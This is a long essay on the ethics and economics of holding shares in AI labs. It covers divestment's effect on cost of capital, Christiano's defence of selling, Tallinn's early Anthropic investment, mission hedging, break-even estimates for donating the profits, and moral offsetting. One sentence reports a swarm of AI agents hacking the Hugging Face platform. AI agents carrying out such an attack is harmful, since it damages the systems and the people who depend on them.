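Gormsen, Huber and Oh (2024), in *Climate Capitalists*, studied companies' own estimates of their cost of capital, since managers act on those estimates. They collected figures that managers mentioned in conference calls with investors. Until 2016, environmentally friendly and unfriendly companies gave similar figures. After that, the friendly companies' estimates averaged about one percentage point lower, and by 2023 the gap was two points. Even a one-point gap is more than 200 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate.

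Governments and central banks also began to favour green companies in those years, and Gormsen and colleagues don't try to separate their effect on the gap from that of private investors. Their study does suggest that a broad movement with official support can raise the cost of capital for companies it opposes. No comparable movement exists against AI labs, so one person who refuses the shares isn't joining a large collective effort.

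A higher cost of capital might also make a company behave worse. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2023) found that heavy polluters emit more per dollar of revenue when their capital becomes more expensive. Cleaner methods cost money now and pay off later, so a company under financial pressure sticks with the dirty ones. Hartzmark and Shue also compared the insurer Travelers with Martin Marietta, which makes building materials and emits about 1,000 times as much carbon per dollar of revenue. If Travelers stopped emitting entirely, it would help the climate only as much as a 0.1% cut by Martin Marietta. Yet ethical investors usually buy companies like Travelers and avoid companies like Martin Marietta.

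A lab that was short of money might likewise put off safety research and release its models sooner. But training a large model also means spending money now for profit later, so a higher cost of capital could slow training too. Hartzmark and Shue accept that raising polluters' costs makes sense for people who want the industry to shrink, and someone who wants to halt AI development is in a similar position. Someone who mainly wants a careful lab to stay careful has more reason to worry about their finding.

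Many economists think investors should keep their shares and vote. In *Exit vs. Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales use the case of the chemical company DuPont, which could have spent $19 million on incinerating a pollutant that did an estimated $350 million of harm. An investor with $500,000 spread across the American stock market would have paid about 19 cents of the cost through her shares, so she would vote for incineration if she cared even slightly about other people. Selling is much less effective in their model. They write in a summary that if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of companies clean up, because the lower share price attracts buyers who don't care about the harm.

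They admit voting achieves nothing where one owner has a majority of the votes. Anthropic's founders have a majority on most matters. They also think selling is better than voting at changing what other people care about. A public campaign against AI shares could therefore matter even if the sales themselves had no effect, but a saver who quietly sells her shares contributes nothing to such a campaign.

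The effect on prices may not last, either. Investors who sell shunned shares tend to earn less, so they control a shrinking part of the market, according to research that the University of Colorado Boulder (2015) publicised.

### Christiano's defence of divestment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, thought people had dismissed these small effects too quickly. He explained why in a blog post, *Analyzing divestment* (Christiano, 2019), and in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

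An investor who already holds the mix of shares that suits her best loses almost nothing by changing it slightly. Suppose that selling 1% of her AI shares costs her the equivalent of $1, because her savings become slightly less diversified. The cost grows with the square of the amount sold, so selling 2% costs her about $4 and selling 10% about $100. The pressure on the companies grows only in proportion to the amount sold, so her first few sales do the most good for their cost. Christiano compared this to a person who gives up only the meat she hardly wanted.

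He also noticed that the standard objection partly cancels itself out. If AI shares behave much like other shares, other investors will readily replace her and her sale will achieve little. But she will also give up little by selling, so the ratio of effect to cost stays about the same.

He suggested that someone could set up a fund that bets against the most harmful companies and buys similar but better ones. People might put 0.1% of their wealth in it and otherwise invest as usual. He admitted that his analysis wasn't very careful and that the total effect would probably be small. Critics replied that the opportunity is quickly exhausted and that setting up such a fund has its own costs.

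The argument is strongest for the first few shares, but Christiano thought it might often make sense to sell every share in a harmful industry, or even to bet against it. A mission hedger could sell some of his shares for the same reason, but he would have to stop sooner, because each share he sells weakens his hedge.

### Why an early round is different

A start-up raising its first money may have only a handful of interested investors. Their money goes to the company, and there is no public market where another buyer would quickly replace them. If the lead investor pulls out, the founders may lose several months or have to give up more of the company to raise the same amount. Animal Ask's *Divestment from animal agriculture*, a report for campaigners against factory farming, concluded that refusing to invest probably has stronger direct effects in the start-up market than in public markets.

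Still, the company might not have needed that investor. Berk and van Binsbergen think that refusing to fund a profitable project usually achieves little because somebody else will step in, but that investors can do a lot of good by funding worthwhile projects that would lose money, because nobody else will. Green and Roth (2025), in *The Allocation of Socially Responsible Capital*, treat investors as competing to own socially valuable companies, and find that the most common ethical strategies do less good and earn less than some alternatives. An early investor therefore has to ask whether others would have invested, how soon and on what terms.

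Tallinn and one of his critics argued about this in the case of Anthropic. The critic wrote that the company would have had a harder time starting up without Tallinn and Moskovitz, and that it could have lost much of its support if the wider AI safety community had opposed it. The critic accepted that opposition would have alienated the founders and lost the community money and influence, but still thought it would have been better to coordinate to stop another such company from starting.

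Tallinn replied that the founders "certainly" wouldn't have had more trouble raising the money, and might even have got a better price. Venture capitalists had funded several other companies started by people who left OpenAI. He believed the founders hadn't wanted investors' desire for profit to strongly influence their early strategy. The critic conceded that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway.

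Tallinn is probably right that Anthropic would have raised the money without him. But if, as he explains, the founders preferred him to a venture capitalist because he would put less pressure on them to make a profit, then replacing him would have changed the company. That could be a good defence of his investment, since he may have helped to keep Anthropic careful, but it conflicts with the claim that he made no difference. If he did make a difference, he may also have helped the company recruit people and grow faster, which is what his critic objects to.

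### Harms made of tiny parts

Suppose one holder's effect on a lab is too small for anyone to notice. In 1975 the philosopher Jonathan Glover used an example to test whether an effect that small excuses the person who causes it. A hundred armed bandits find a hundred unarmed villagers eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, which contains a hundred beans, and eats it. The next week the bandits have moral doubts about this, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. The villagers go just as hungry as before, but each bandit can now claim that he made no noticeable difference to any of them.

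Glover thought this excuse was absurd. He proposed that when many small acts add up to a noticeable harm, each person is responsible for their share of it. Each bandit takes a hundredth of each of a hundred lunches, so he is responsible for one whole lunch.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a thousand torturers who each press a button. Each press increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small for any of them to feel, but together the presses cause agony. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

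These cases are a good answer to a shareholder who says that his effect is too small to count, but a weaker answer to one who says that somebody else would take his place. The villagers would have eaten if all the bandits had stayed at home, but if all of Anthropic's worried shareholders sold, other investors would buy the shares and the lab would probably carry on. A group that could stop the lab would have to include many of those other investors.

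Suppose a second gang is waiting to take any beans the first gang leaves. No bandit can now save a villager's lunch by refusing to steal it, but stealing it would still be wrong, just as it is wrong to loot a television that somebody else would have taken. However, the bandit takes food that belongs to the villagers, whereas someone who buys a listed share pays a willing seller. The comparison counts against the shareholder only if owning the share is itself a way of taking part in the lab's wrongdoing, as Sandbu and Langtry believe and Smith denies.

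Parfit also gave an example in which replaceability is an excellent reason. A hundred miners are trapped, and four people can save them by standing on a platform that raises a lift. One of the four knows that if she leaves, a fifth person will take her place, and that she can save ten other people elsewhere on her own. Parfit thought she should go. If she stayed to claim a quarter of the credit for saving the miners, ten people would die and no more miners would be saved. An investor who appeals to replaceability has a much stronger case if he, too, can point to some good that wouldn't happen without him.

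### Small chances of a large effect

Some acts usually have no effect but occasionally have a large one. Shelly Kagan discussed a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but every 25th customer prompts him to order another 25 chickens. A customer who doesn't know her place in the count has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 deaths, so on average she causes one death.

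Companies may respond to investors in a similar way. A company can't build a tenth of a data centre, so one person's sale might have no effect or a disproportionately large one, as Broccardo and colleagues note. Mark Budolfson objected to reasoning like Kagan's because real supply chains have slack. Shops throw away unsold meat, and farmers don't plan around single chickens, so one customer's chance of changing anything may be far smaller than the simple calculation gives. Labs also have slack, and wouldn't cancel a project because their shares had fallen by a cent.

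In an online discussion of AI investments, one participant very roughly estimated the effect of selling $300,000 of Microsoft shares. They guessed that the sale would lower the share price by one cent for a month, which would raise Microsoft's borrowing costs by about $5,000 and reduce its spending on AI by about $500. They also noted that Microsoft had been buying back its own shares, so a lower price might save it money.

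Even an effect of this size could matter when the stakes are so high. At the same rate, selling $1,000 of shares would reduce AI spending by about $1.67. Suppose a lab spends $100 billion on work that carries a 1% risk of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths, and that every dollar adds equally to the risk. The sale would then prevent about 0.0013 expected deaths, equivalent to a 1-in-750 chance of saving someone's life, which would be a very good reason to buy shares in a different company instead.

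The most doubtful part of this calculation is the assumption that less spending means less risk. If Anthropic spends less, its rivals may win its customers and spend more. A shareholder who thinks Anthropic is the careful lab would expect this shift to make the world more dangerous, so the same calculation gives him a reason to buy. A shareholder therefore has to decide whether his lab increases or reduces risk before he can use the calculation.

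### The chemist's replacement

Bernard Williams was interested in the last step of the argument. In his example, George, an unemployed chemist, knows that a keener man will take a weapons job if he refuses it. Williams also gave George practical reasons to accept. He is in poor health and has small children, and his wife, who has to work to support them, sees nothing particularly wrong with the research. The older colleague who found him the job doesn't much like the research either, but points out that the laboratory will continue without George. If George refused, his family would be worse off and the weapons research would advance further.

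Williams nevertheless thought that George might be right to refuse. In his view, people are more responsible for what they do themselves than for what they could have prevented others from doing. George's opposition to these weapons is part of who he is. If he had to set it aside whenever other people's plans made that efficient, his own convictions would hardly guide his life.

After watching an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of AI, one investor sold shares in Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta. The investor didn't expect the sale to change the course of AI, but wrote, "I don't want to invest in the end of humanity." George would understand that reason. But Tallinn could equally say that investing to fund more safety work fits his own deepest convictions.

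Glover was more suspicious of refusals like George's. He discussed Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's line that a lie may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover worried that people who live by this rule can care too much about their own purity while others suffer the consequences. The worry hardly applies to a saver who refuses listed shares, because the next owner of a tiny stake will do no more damage than she would. An early investor is more like George, because if he refuses, his replacement may care less about safety and have a real say in the company.

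### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

The first step of the argument treats everyone else's choices as fixed. Suppose only ten investors could fund a certain lab, any one of them could pay for it alone, and all ten would rather it didn't exist. Each reasons that one of the others will pay, so he might as well have the profits. All ten offer money and the lab opens. Each was right that someone else would pay, but together they have funded a lab that none of them wanted.

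One way to avoid this is to choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way. Functional decision theory (FDT) develops this idea into a general theory of rational choice, in which a person should treat her decision as the output of a way of thinking that other people may also use. The simplest case is a game between two copies of the same computer program. Both copies will make the same move, so if one cooperates, the other will too.

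Tallinn accepts that critics of his investment have a fair point from this perspective. He described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and said that the policies of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute had in practice been correlated with his. If their choices tend to be correlated, he can't assess his own by assuming that theirs would have stayed the same had he chosen differently.

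Dai, whose refusal to invest prompted the concession, doesn't rely on this argument himself. He suspects that different people's choices have very little logical connection, because people differ in their appetite for risk, their ethical beliefs, their hunches about AI safety and their guesses about what others intend. The group whose decisions are logically connected to one person's might therefore be tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". Others in the discussion were less sure. One thought the connection could be a matter of degree, so that the choices of people who think somewhat alike would be partly connected. Another thought that someone who cooperates because of FDT can expect to influence only other people who believe in FDT, which would leave out most investors.

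People can also ask "what if everyone did that?" without believing that their choices are linked. Someone who walks across newly sown grass may know that nobody will copy her and still be taking unfair advantage of everyone who goes round. Dai's doubts don't affect this version of the question, but both versions are hard to apply to venture capitalists. If every investor who worried about extinction had refused to fund Anthropic in 2021, people who didn't worry about it could still have funded it, so the refusal might not have stopped the lab. A policy that covered everybody would require agreement from people who reason very differently.

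Tallinn could also adopt a more careful policy of investing only when people who don't follow the policy would supply the money anyway. If all ten investors in the example followed it, none of them would pay and the lab wouldn't open. The policy does allow him to invest if indifferent venture capitalists would otherwise fund the lab. But he has to judge whether they would have, and he stands to make a fortune if he decides that they would. Investors who don't trust themselves with that judgement could agree to stay out of early rounds, where a wrong guess would do the most damage.

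## The reply that the profits pay for mitigation

When critics ask Tallinn why he invests in AI when he is so worried about it, he replies that well-known founders can raise money without him, that he gives away more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations more if AI advances quickly. He says he is open to a better policy than investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, but that it would have to account for all three points.

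If founders can easily raise money elsewhere, the investor's money does little harm. He gives more when he is richer, but that is a reason to buy anything that rises in value, including supermarket shares. Only the claim about fast progress is a reason to buy AI shares in particular, and it is the idea behind mission hedging.

### Owning what you oppose

The economist Roth Tran named mission hedging and modeled it formally in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015). Foundations at the time either sold shares in companies they opposed or told their money managers to ignore what the companies did. Roth Tran thought both approaches overlooked when a charity most needs money. A charity that fights lung cancer needs more money when smoking rises, which is also when tobacco shares do well, so it might want to own more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would. A later post on the Effective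 Altruism Forum extended the advice to individual donors and suggested that people worried about AI could buy shares in the companies that might speed it up.

In Roth Tran's model, a foundation that moves a dollar from one asset to another can expect its mission to gain approximately

E[V] × E[R] + Cov(V, R)

Here R is how much more the new asset earns than the old one, and V is how much good an extra dollar does. Both depend on how the future turns out. E[V] and E[R] are their averages, and Cov(V, R) is positive if R tends to be high when V is high. An investor who only wants money can ignore the covariance, but a positive covariance can make a mediocre investment worthwhile for a foundation.

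The forum post gave an example about climate change in which warming is equally likely to be mild or severe. Donating $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. A $1 million fund invested in an ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 in either case, which buys 2,750 years on average. If the fund is invested in fossil-fuel shares, it earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe. That is only $35,000 on average, but it buys an average of 3,050 years, because most of the money comes when donations do the most good.

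Now suppose that $1,000 buys 100 years in the mild future and only 10 in the severe one. The fossil-fuel shares then buy 800 years on average, and the ordinary portfolio still buys 2,750. With AI, it isn't obvious in which future a donation does more good. Fast progress makes safety work more urgent, but it also leaves less time for research to finish, and beyond some point no donation would help. In one attempt to model this choice for AI, mission hedging usually did worse than an ordinary portfolio. Tallinn's claim that his donations matter more when AI moves fast therefore needs its own argument.

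The forum post also warned that mission hedging backfires if the investment enables harm that wouldn't have happened otherwise. Its example was seed money for a start-up with a harmful new tobacco product. Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round, so his investment looks like this kind, unless he is right that others would have funded the company.

### How harmful the lab's money would have to be

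Even if the hedging argument fails, AI shares might grow faster than other shares and leave more to give away. Suppose a donor has $1 million to invest and will give 80% of what it becomes to mitigation. If AI shares would turn it into $10 million and an index fund would turn it into $2 million, she would give $8 million by choosing AI shares and $1.6 million by choosing the index fund, a difference of $6.4 million.

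She has to weigh this against whatever the lab gained from her. If 5% of her stake was money the lab would otherwise have lacked, the lab gained $50,000. Her extra donations are 128 times as large, so the reply fails only if a dollar to the lab does over 128 times the harm that a donated dollar prevents. If the lab would otherwise have lacked the whole $1 million, the threshold is 6.4 times.

Suppose again that $100 billion of lab spending carries a 1% risk of extinction and that every dollar adds equally to it. If a lab dollar does 128 times the harm that a donated dollar prevents, then $10 billion of safety work lowers the risk of extinction by only about 0.0008 percentage points. If it does 6.4 times the harm, the same work lowers the risk by about 0.016 points. Most people who think safety work helps at all would expect more than that from $10 billion. But some critics think nobody knows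 how to make superintelligence safe, and they may well expect less.

The result also depends on how well the shares do. If they triple while the index doubles, the extra donations shrink to $800,000, and the break-even figures fall from 128 and 6.4 to 16 and 0.8. If they do no better than the index, there is no extra money to donate.

Early investors have earned much more than ten times their money. At the 350-fold return that someone once mentioned to Dai, the $1 million would yield about $278 million in extra donations. That is 278 times what the lab received, even if nobody else would have supplied any of that money. However, a dollar probably did more for Anthropic in 2021 than it would now, because it helped the company hire its first staff and start training models sooner.

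Someone who buys listed shares probably gives a lab little money, but she also can't expect anything like a 350-fold return. In the rough estimate for Microsoft, selling $300,000 of shares cut spending on AI by $500. At that rate, buying $1 million of shares would give a lab less than $2,000. For Anthropic's shares to grow even tenfold from the listing, the company's value would have to rise from $1.5 trillion to $15 trillion.

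### Money that arrives too late

The calculation assumes that the donor can sell her shares while the money is still useful, but early investors in a private company often can't. Tallinn has called this a big constraint on his giving, and he accepts that investing in start-ups and redistributing the proceeds "does not work too well" if powerful AI is very close.

His published grants are consistent with that. They go through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommended about $16 million in 2022 and $41 million in 2024. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) put the expected total for the 2025 round at $34.92 million, and the fund planned to give $20–40 million in 2026. So his listed giving more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 and then stopped growing, while AI companies kept becoming much more valuable. Tallinn has blamed illiquid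 investments and the price of cryptocurrency, and says about half of his giving doesn't appear on the fund's page.

Anthropic's listing should make it easier for him to sell his shares. But he expects human extinction within a few years unless people keep AI under control, and a research group that gets its first grant in 2027 might not have results until 2029.

An investor could also have given the money away immediately. Donating $1 million in 2021 would have put far less into safety work than the $8 million in the example, but years earlier. If a dollar spent on safety did ten times as much good in 2021 as in 2027, the immediate gift was the better choice. The field was tiny in 2021, so a grant could start a line of research, though fewer people were able to use one.

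More recent evidence suggests that safety money hasn't lost its value quickly. Coefficient Giving increased its grants for technical safety research from $40 million in 2024 to more than $140 million in 2025, and one of its grantmakers judged that each dollar did about as much good as before, though he could be wrong and has some interest in thinking so. Transformer described the reasoning of a donor named Kaufman, who concluded from the expected large influx of Anthropic money that a dollar is worth more to charities now than next year, when they should have plenty.

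If half of the $6.4 million arrives too late to make any difference, the break-even figures of 128 and 6.4 fall to 64 and 3.2.

### Money that goes to other causes

Donors may also keep the money or spend it on something else. The founders can revoke their pledge. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by AsiaOne, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects people who got rich from AI to feel more urgency than earlier donors did. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was willing to bet at even odds that Dario Amodei would donate less than $1 billion by June 2027.

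A founder could keep the pledge without spending anything on safety. In the essay where he set it out, Amodei worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Sataua reported, which is a reason to give money to poor people or displaced workers. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work has influenced many technology donors, hopes the new fortunes will go to fighting extreme poverty. These may be excellent uses of money, but they don't make AI less dangerous.

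Anthropic's own charitable fund, which may help workers harmed by AI, isn't mainly for safety either. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company said much of its safety research would continue in-house and that the fund's shares would not be used for lobbying or political giving. A group lobbying for a law to slow the labs down would therefore need other funding.

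Tallinn has a better record on this point. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that about $30 million, or 86% of the money in his 2025 round, went to organisations working on AI.

Other AI wealth has begun to reach safety work. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had announced $130 million in grants by mid-2026 and planned to give $1 billion that year, according to *AI safety funder bulletin*, a survey of the field's funders. But the $1 billion also has to cover medical research, economic projects and community groups. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that makes both grants and for-profit investments, planned to give up to $100 million, more than triple its previous year's total. Longview Philanthropy, which advises rich donors, had directed $89 million to reducing AI risk by the end of 2025 and $266 million by June 2026.

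This is a big increase, but the survey found that nearly all the large funders had been in the field for years and that people newly worried about AI had contributed little so far. The biggest funder, Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose fortune came from Facebook rather than an AI lab. The growth of safety funding is therefore only weak evidence so far that owning shares in AI labs pays for safety.

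The forecasts are much larger. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion for philanthropy. Giving away a tenth each year would mean $37 billion, The Next Web reported. If even 5% of that went to safety, it would provide $1.85 billion a year. But the estimate depends on high share prices and on people keeping their word. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that he had "basically no idea" what the future would bring, because Anthropic's donors are a lot of individuals.

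If half of the money that arrives in time goes to other causes, the break-even figures fall again, from 64 and 3.2 to 32 and 1.6.

### Grants that do harm

Dai's more basic doubt was whether grants made from the returns would do more good than harm. His first example of well-meaning people making things worse was Anthropic itself. Tallinn has acknowledged that uncertainty about whether a grant helps or hurts comes up repeatedly in the debates over his own funding rounds.

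Safety grants can backfire. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell, which gives the lab more money to build the next one. A charity might train promising young researchers who then leave to build more powerful models. One critic on the Effective Altruism Forum feared that Anthropic's money would pay for large numbers of technical researchers whose work would reassure legislators while the labs kept racing.

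However, some grants have funded work that even the labs' critics should want. Coefficient Giving gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a safety organisation, in November 2025. When a swarm of AI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face the following July, OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse the attack. Berger said that organisations like Redwood clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but it is hard to think who else would have funded them.

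A donor can lower the risk that their donations backfire by paying for work that restrains the labs directly. Tallinn's stated priorities include certifying data centres, making companies liable for harm, setting speed limits on AI development and building off-switches. Such measures are unlikely to speed up AI. However, a critic told him that most of them were too complicated and too easy to evade, and that veto committees, another of his priorities, would create a false sense of security. The critic preferred to fund local campaigns against new data centres. Tallinn replied that the list badly needed updating and passed the criticism on to the people revising it.

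If seven dollars in ten do good and the other three do as much harm per dollar, the net benefit is only 40% of what it would be if all ten did good. The break-even figures then fall from 32 and 1.6 to about 13 and 0.64. If half the money did harm, there would be no net benefit to offset what the lab gained.

All these discounts are invented, and an investor like Tallinn, who gives mostly to AI safety, should apply smaller ones. A donor whose investment hardly helped the lab still has a good case after applying all of them. But if the lab needed every dollar, she does more harm than good once a dollar invested in the lab does two-thirds as much harm as a dollar given to safety prevents. So the claim that the profits pay for mitigation depends heavily on the claim that somebody else would have funded the lab, except when the returns are as enormous as those of Anthropic's first investors.

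### Whether good results cancel a wrong

A critic could agree that the investor has made the world safer overall and still think he did wrong by backing a reckless lab. His donations might count as a moral offset, which is a good act meant to cancel the harm or risk of another act by the same person.

Thomas Foerster examined the general idea in *Moral Offsetting* (2019). Air travelers often pay to remove as much carbon from the air as their flights emit. A man who eats meat might likewise donate to an animal charity to make up for it. Hardly anyone thinks this works for every wrong, since saving a hundred patients does not permit a surgeon to murder one. A different problem for utilitarians is that the meat-eater would do more good by both donating and giving up meat.

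In *Offsetting and Risk Imposition* (2022), Christian Barry and Garrett Cullity ask whether someone who exposes people to too much risk can make that conduct permissible by also doing something that lowers risk by the same amount. They conclude that this is sometimes possible, but not always.

The reply depends partly on who ends up safer. Suppose a haulier wants to drive a heavy lorry over a village's old footbridge, making it slightly more likely to collapse. If he first strengthens the bridge by more than the lorry will weaken it, the villagers are safer than if he had never come, and it is hard to see what they could complain about. If he strengthens a bridge in the next valley instead, he may save just as many lives. But the villagers are now in more danger for his convenience, and they can reasonably object that making other people safer doesn't make up for that.

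Extinction would kill everybody, so if an investor's money raises the risk of it by one in a billion and his grants lower that risk by three in a billion, everyone who bears the extra risk also gets the protection. He is like the haulier who strengthens the same bridge. Most other attempts at moral offsetting lack this advantage, which makes Tallinn's defence stronger than that of a tobacco investor who gives his profits to a children's hospital.

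The advantage disappears if the money goes to something other than mitigation. Mosquito nets save children who might otherwise die of malaria, but a retired teacher in Chile, whose risk of extinction is slightly higher because of the lab, gets nothing from them. An Anthropic founder who gave billions to global health might do more good than almost anyone in history without compensating that teacher.

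Even grants for AI safety offset only some of the danger. If hackers use a lab's model to shut down a hospital in 2027, the patients who die get no benefit from research that makes models safer in 2030, or from grants aimed only at preventing extinction.

Tyler John, Amanda Askell and Hayden Wilkinson raised a related objection to carbon offsets in *The Moral Inefficiency of Carbon Offsetting* (2024). They argued that ordinary offsets don't reverse the harm of the original emissions or help the same people, so a passenger who wants to make up for a flight has little reason to prefer them to a charity that does more good. (Askell works at Anthropic, where she helps to shape Claude's character.) Their argument has less force against an investor who lowers the risk of extinction, because extinction would have the same victims whatever caused it. It has more force when AI might hurt thousands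 of people rather than everyone.

An investor might use their conclusion to defend the mosquito nets, arguing that if he can't protect exactly the people he endangered, he may as well help whoever needs it most. But then he is no longer undoing what he did to anybody, so he is relying on the view that it is acceptable to endanger some people to help others more, and someone who already believed that wouldn't need an offset.

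The reply can also count the same gift twice. If a billionaire ought to give away most of her money anyway, donating it fulfils that duty and can't also make up for something else she did. The break-even calculation partly avoids this mistake, because it counts only the $6.4 million that the donor wouldn't have had without the AI shares. But if Goodin and Barry are right that people should give up what they gain from a wrong, she may owe that money too. Donating it would then fulfil her duty to give up the gain, but she would still have to make up for any complicity in the wrong itself.

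The investor has one excuse that the air passenger lacks. He has the extra money to give only because he invested, whereas the passenger could have paid for the offset without flying. Roth Tran's defence of mission hedging relies on similar reasoning. It starts from the principle, discussed by the philosopher William Irvine, that it is wrong to enable others to do wrong. One version of the principle makes an exception when refusing would have even worse consequences, and Roth Tran accepted that mission hedging needs this exception. The investor can claim it only if his donations outweigh what he gave the lab, so the doubts about timing, other causes and backfiring grants apply here too.

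Irvine also asked what would happen if everybody made the same investment. Roth Tran replied that only foundations with a particular mission would buy the shares that hedge it, and that together they would rarely own enough to matter. That is a good answer for a cancer charity with some tobacco shares, or for a saver who buys Anthropic on the stock market, but a poor one for Anthropic's first big funding round, in which two of the best-known investors feared what the company might build.

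How far an offset helps also depends on what makes an investor complicit. If he is complicit because he contributes to the danger, as Lepora and Goodin think, he can reply that his actions reduced the danger overall, though Lepora and Goodin might still blame him for the investment itself. If he is complicit because the lab acts on his behalf, his donations don't answer the objection. Even if Sandbu's backer gave his whole share of the loot to the police, the burglar would still have been stealing for him.

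## How the objections fall on different holders

Sandbu's backer paid for the burglar's tools, but most people with money in an AI lab have a less direct connection to it. Suppose that the lab is reckless and that the holders have heard about the danger. The charges then apply roughly like this:

| Holder | Complicity | Benefiting from harm | Tainted money | Endorsement | Hypocrisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
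| Early investor | Strong, but weaker if others would have paid | Strong | Weak | Strong | Strong if he condemns the race |
| Employee | Strong for a researcher, because of her work | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Strong if she condemns the lab |
| Saver | Disputed | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Strong if she tells others not to buy |
| Index-fund holder | Weak | Weak | Weak | None | Weak |
| Charity | None, unless it keeps the shares | Weak | Depends on its work | Moderate if it thanks the donor publicly | Strong if it calls such money dirty |

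An employee's complicity comes mostly from her work. A researcher who sold all her shares would still train the same models. But accepting shares as pay also helps fund the lab. If the lab gives her $300,000 of stock units instead of salary, it keeps $300,000 in cash that it can spend on computers. An investor who bought $300,000 of new shares would help it about as much.

If an employee turns down her shares and the lab doesn't pay her cash instead, the lab gets her work for less and the other shareholders own a slightly bigger part of the company. If the lab does pay her cash, she still gains from its business, though her salary won't triple if the AI race speeds up.

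The saver gives the lab neither work nor money. But she picked this company out of thousands because she expected to gain from it, so the objection to benefiting applies to her more strongly than her small stake suggests. Sandbu and Langtry think the lab acts on her behalf and Smith doesn't, so her complicity is disputed.

An index-fund holder may have far more money in AI companies than the saver does. If a fifth of her $400,000 pension is in companies linked to AI, her stake is $80,000, compared with perhaps $3,000 for the saver. But the objections to her holding are weak, because she didn't choose the companies and would have to rearrange her whole pension to avoid them.

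A charity that immediately sells donated shares keeps no stake in the lab. It still gains from the lab's success, much as Goode's salary depended on smoking, but it spends the money on its work. Nobody else has a better claim to the donor's money, so the complaint about tainted money is serious mainly for charities that judge AI labs.

### Refusing, selling and swapping

An outside investor who refuses the shares, as Dai did, avoids all five charges, but he has no gains to give away.

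Sandbu and Langtry care most about ownership, and selling ends it. But selling can't undo what an early investor's money paid for in 2021, and the seller keeps the gain. Someone who bought Anthropic at the offer price of $83 and sold at the first day's close of $97.17 made about $14 a share. If she sold because she had decided the lab was reckless, Butt would say she can't seriously condemn it and keep the $14. She may instead have sold only because the price looked high, and an observer couldn't tell which reason she had.

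A holder could swap her AI shares for an index fund. In an online discussion, one critic of AI investments defended index funds as roughly neutral, because AI companies will become a smaller part of the index if regulation hurts them. Another participant replied that the same is true of a portfolio with 95% in AI shares. The reply seems right. An index fund weights AI companies by their market value, and investors currently value them very highly. Swapping therefore helps answer the objections about endorsement and about choosing this gain on purpose, but she still gains if AI companies do well.

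Funds without AI companies are hard to find. One fund mentioned in the discussion excludes technology companies, including Microsoft, Apple and the chipmakers, but at the time it still held Amazon, Meta, Google and Tesla. One participant pointed out that AI could raise profits throughout the economy, so an investor who wanted to be fully neutral might have to bet against AI companies to cancel the indirect benefit. But she would then make money if a lab collapsed after an accident, so the objection that she profits from harm would still apply.

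The critic also gave a reason to own assets that rise when AI shares fall. Someone who thinks donations can't help if AI advances quickly should want to have more money if AI stalls, because her donations could still do some good then. This is mission hedging with the opposite bet, and it follows from Roth Tran's formula just as the usual version does.

### Giving the gain away

People who keep their shares can still give up the private gain, but some promises to do so are much firmer than others. The founders can back out of theirs, while one Anthropic employee has described signing a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity.

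Anthropic matches such pledges, adding three shares for every share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for every share pledged by newer staff. About half the staff take part. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cited a TechCrunch estimate that they have pledged about $23 billion of stock, which Anthropic would match with roughly $53 billion more.

The employee with the binding pledge explained that the company matches up to half of an early employee's equity, and up to a quarter of a later one's. An early employee with $10 million of shares could pledge $5 million, the company would add $15 million, and charities would get $20 million. If she refused the shares, charities would get nothing. The company issues new shares to fund the match, which slightly reduces the other shareholders' stakes. If shareholders owe the world something for the danger, the match makes all of them pay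 a little of it. But she keeps $5 million, and the charge of benefiting still applies to that.

A binding promise can also commit the money to the wrong use. The same employee thought the pledge might have been a mistake, because political donations might do more good than charitable ones. American charities can't support candidates, so a donor who thinks new laws are the best protection against catastrophe may regret promising so much to charities.

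Many of the shares will go into donor-advised funds, which are accounts that can pay out only to charities. The donor usually gets a tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. She can't take the money back, so the account removes her private gain more reliably than a revocable pledge does. But these accounts have no annual payout requirement. A million dollars of shares contributed in 2027 could still be there in 2040, having prevented nothing. If a donor has a duty to spend money on prevention, she doesn't fulfill it by opening the account.

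A donor-advised fund doesn't remove bias either. The critic of AI investments argued that any generous donor would love to have a billion dollars to give away, so AI shares in the fund could still make a donor reluctant to support stopping the labs.

### The Moskovitz and Tuna transfer

Moskovitz donated to OpenAI in its early days and then quarrelled with its leaders as it became more of a business, according to the New York Times story that Jacobine excerpted. He and Tuna later invested in the 2021 round of Anthropic, which was supposed to be different.

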